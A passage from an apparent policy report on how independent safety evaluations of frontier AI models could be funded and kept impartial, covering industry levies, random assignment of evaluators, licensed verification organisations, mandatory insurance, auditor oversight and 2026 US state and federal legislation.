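|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 40% | $72 million | $48 million |
| B | $30 billion | 30% | $36 million | $36 million |
| C | $8 billion | 25% | $9.6 million | $30 million |
| D | $2 billion | 5% | $2.4 million | $6 million |

The levy comes to 0.12 per cent of the four developers' combined revenue, so it would hardly affect what they build. It could still affect how they keep their accounts, and C would pay about three times as much under one base as under the other.

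Revenue is easy to check because financial auditors already examine it. But C could use its strongest models internally for a year without paying a larger levy, even though internal use carries its own risks. A company that earns most of its money from advertising would have to separate its AI revenue from the rest, and would have a reason to classify as much of it as possible as advertising. If the levy applied to total revenue instead, the company would pay it on business that needs no safety evaluation.

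Computing power is a better guide to how much a developer trains, but outsiders can't see it, and the measure depends on which uses are counted. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying only on the computing used for pretraining, since reinforcement learning and running finished models have become more important. Suppose the levy left out some of these uses and A moved a quarter of its computing into them. A's bill would fall from $48 million to $40 million, and because the budget is fixed, its competitors would pay the other $8 million.

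A levy on all computing would also charge developers for running safety tests. An exemption would fix that but would reward developers for labelling ordinary training runs as safety tests.

If the base were capital spending, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, a developer that builds its own data centres would pay on them, while one that rents computing from a cloud company might pay very little. A government could reduce such distortions by raising half of the budget from each of two bases. If those were revenue and computing, A would pay $60 million, B $36 million, C $19.8 million and D $4.2 million, and A would save only $4 million by moving the same computing.

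Charging for each evaluation would be worse than any of these bases for a levy. If each test cost $250,000, a developer could save money by having fewer models tested. Under a levy, a developer pays the same amount however often its models are evaluated.

### Assignment, government testing and public purchasing

A regulator could choose the evaluator while the developer continues to pay. If there are five qualified evaluators and one is known to be lenient, a developer with a free choice can hire the lenient one every year. If the regulator assigns evaluators at random each year, the developer gets the lenient one about once in five years, and that evaluator wins no extra work by being lenient. The regulator would also have to set the fee, or the developer could pay a strict evaluator too little to do the job properly.

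Evaluators are less interchangeable than the firms that measured chimney gases in Gujarat. A group that tests for deception may know little about biology, so the regulator might have only two or three evaluators to pick from at random. Picking at random between even two would help, because neither could win business from the other by being easier on developers. A developer would still need a way to object to an evaluator with a real conflict of interest. If the regulator ruled on such objections, the developer couldn't quietly reject a critic on security grounds, as OpenAI could when it screens Transluce's staff for their pilot.

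Many governments would struggle to run such a system. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that a state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year, not including any testing, on an early version of a programme to enrol AI auditors and receive complaints about them. But once a government has a list of qualified evaluators, which a licensing system also needs, drawing names from it costs almost nothing.

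Governments can also test models with their own staff. The British government's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. They put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20, and say that CAISI, the American counterpart, has substantially fewer resources than the British institute. But a government institute without a legal right of access needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, as METR does. A government that wants its own companies to lead in AI may also be reluctant to publish an alarming result. Public reports on government tests are uncommon, although the British institute shares more than most.

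A government that buys evaluations can use specialists it couldn't hire permanently. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, already has a small contract with METR. Competitive tenders could give other evaluators a customer that isn't an AI developer. The purchasing office would need staff who can tell whether a bid is thorough or merely cheap. Otherwise it could end up like the British health authorities of the 1990s, which could compare hospitals' prices but not their death rates.

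### Licensed verification organisations

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the leading versions of the independent verification organization (IVO) model. In the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's version, called "regulatory markets", governments would license private regulators and hold them accountable for safety, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, compares his version to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon fall out of date. They say competing private verifiers could update their methods much faster than a legislature could.

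The Institute's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Competition among verifiers could then lower standards, as it seems to have done among credit rating agencies. This could happen without bribery. If one IVO required two months of testing and another accepted two weeks, a developer could hire the faster one and truthfully call itself certified.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", in a statement that Webull republished. Under Fathom's proposal, the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. In the condition for truthful reporting, revocation raises R, the inspector's loss when a false pass is discovered.

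The threat of losing a licence deters IVOs little if disasters are too rare to show which IVOs are lenient. Suppose models approved by a lenient IVO have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, against 0.2 per cent for models approved by a careful one. After five years, about 90 per cent of lenient IVOs would still have a clean record, as would 99 per cent of careful ones. A government that judged them only by disasters would renew nearly every licence. To tell them apart, it would have to examine their methods and repeat some of their tests, which requires much of the expertise that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary.

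The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give the US Department of Commerce some of the necessary powers. Each of the largest developers would have to retain a licensed IVO and give it unredacted records and access to staff (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to issue a new report. It would have to alert the government to an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

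The department could also order further assessments at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. If it used a different IVO from the one the developer hired, these assessments would work much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But the provision leaves open who would choose or pay the second IVO.

The same bill weakens another deterrent by protecting licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, though, a small evaluator might refuse the work, because one court judgement could exceed everything it will ever earn. With this immunity, the main deterrent left is the threat of losing the licence, and its strength depends heavily on how closely the department checks IVOs.

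### Mandatory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of letting them hire their own verifiers. An insurer that underestimates a risk pays with its own capital, so it has a reason to hire a strict evaluator. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but an insurer that charged too little would eventually lose money.

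Inspection and insurance have been combined before. Koivula and Tlaie describe a steam boiler explosion that killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a type of organisation that now tests products from cars to medical devices. But an AI disaster could harm people in many countries at once, not just those nearby. Koivula and Tlaie therefore see insurance as a long-term addition to their fund that would need strong liability laws.

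An insurer also cares only about the part of a disaster that it has to pay for. Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of cover, and its model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. An evaluation costing $8 million would lead to safeguards that halve this chance. The public's expected loss would fall by $250 million a year, but the insurer's would fall by only $5 million, so the insurer wouldn't buy the evaluation unless the required cover exceeded $1.6 billion.

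Nobody knows whether the chance is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Insurers usually estimate risks from past claims, and there have been no claims for AI catastrophes. An uncertain insurer may charge far too much or refuse cover, and under a mandate a refusal could stop a developer from operating at all. The counterargument is that someone has to judge these risks anyway, and an insurer at least loses money if it judges badly. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural customers for audits. They want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require the developers they buy from to have explicit cover for those risks.

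Insurance may work better for smaller and more frequent losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records. Insurers would soon have enough claims to compare developers, and evaluators would learn which of their tests predict losses. Insurers and evaluators would learn much less about a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

### Developer-paid audits with oversight

Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, regulators, large business customers and an industry levy as possible payers, and think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. But they don't recommend any single payment model, because the evidence is so limited. Their proposals for protecting auditors' independence would mostly work even if developers continued to pay.

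Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor, and the AEF-1 standard is an early step towards them. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at several levels and in different specialities. Auditors could choose their own measures and widen the scope of an audit if they found something unexpected. The developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would receive a redacted version. A conclusion would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, for instance after the developer changed the model.

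Brundage and colleagues propose that an "auditor of auditors" supervise all this, modeled on the non-profit body that Congress created to oversee company auditors after Enron collapsed. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of audit quality, which would make careless audits more likely to be caught.

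The developer would still choose its auditor, though, and could replace a strict one the following year. In the condition for truthful reporting, supervision raises s and R, but k, the added chance of losing the client, may stay as high as before. Standard terms could lower k if they committed a developer to the same auditor for several years, or required the developer to explain a dismissal to the oversight body. Under a long contract, however, auditors may grow too friendly with the staff they see every year.

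Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce also helped write the proposal, and they have an interest in the outcome because demand for such groups would grow if audits became normal. Their experience also makes the proposal detailed, and contributors didn't have to endorse every claim in it.

Cooling-off periods, another part of the plan, make people wait before they move between a developer and an auditor. They stop a researcher from reviewing last year's colleagues or softening a report in the hope of a job. In a field of a few hundred specialists, many of whom used to work for developers, the rule could leave auditors short of staff. A narrower rule that only bars researchers from auditing their former employer does less harm. With four large developers, a researcher who has just left OpenAI could still audit the other three immediately. Auditors may find the wait before joining a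 developer harder to accept, because it delays a move to a better-paid job at a company they know well.

A researcher who leaves a developer may be unable to sell their shares in it for some time. Koivula and Tlaie mention that an assessor could unwillingly keep a stake in a company this way. An evaluator that hires such a researcher could keep them off audits of their former employer until they have sold the shares.

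### What current law requires

So far, no American law takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party for an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

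The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the largest first fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue.

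The Illinois audit tests whether a developer follows its own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must cover, including cybersecurity, catastrophic risks and the use of models inside the company. But a developer that promises little on those subjects will comply more easily than one that makes precise commitments. An auditor could give the vaguer developer a clean report and criticise the more precise one, even if the latter was safer.

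California passed two laws on the same day. SB 813 became law, although the Institute for Law and AI writes that it failed. The official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the governor approved it on 9 September 2026 as chapter 179 of that year's statutes, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the same chapter and date. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also announced the signing in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

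The Institute's description matches an early version of the bill, under which the attorney general would have accredited private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed that protection before passing the bill.

The law as passed is modest. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish the criteria for designating an AI auditor as an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each year it must report any funding changes that bear on its independence. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

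California's other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and after that only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the register. Earlier versions required 12-month cooling-off periods in both directions between auditors and the companies they audit. The official summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking a job with the audited company during the audit and a general rule against interests that would impair independence. An auditor could apparently take a job with the company soon after signing the report.

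Connecticut is testing the IVO model on a small scale under Public Act 26-15 (Digital Policy Alert, *AI consumer transparency and minor user protection regulation*). The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of the April 2026 bill describes a pilot with up to five organisations from July 2027 to June 2030. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own measures, which gives developers a reason to choose the definition that is easiest to meet. To guard against this, the state must approve each organisation and agree minimum standards with it. The state can withdraw approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the verification was meant to prevent.

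A developer in the Connecticut pilot could use its certificate as evidence in some private lawsuits, but not against the state. It would lose this benefit if it had acted recklessly, misled the organisation or failed to make a required correction. It is unclear from the analysis who pays. The consumer protection department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 18 months after it starts, which is probably too early to learn much about rare harms.

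The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the developers that sign it to independent external evaluation, including after a model is on the market. Brundage and colleagues explain that signing, though voluntary, gives a developer a presumption of complying with the EU's AI Act. They report that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026. The commitment also depends on finding qualified evaluators, so a shortage of experts can excuse a developer from outside evaluation altogether. A developer that would prefer no evaluation therefore has little reason to help end the shortage.

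The White House Accord's call for outside auditors or evaluators is voluntary too. The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this practice with federal duties. Representatives from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Besides setting IVO rules for the largest developers, the bill would require a wider group of developers to commission an annual audit like the one in Illinois. Developers could pay the auditor as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, a much stronger threat than the Illinois fines if a violation continues for months.

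Under the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, large developers would also pay a small levy to cover the cost of registering them with the Department of Commerce, but not the cost of audits. Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on the market for IVOs, including how many hold a licence. Congress would therefore learn within a year if the largest developers came to share two or three IVOs.
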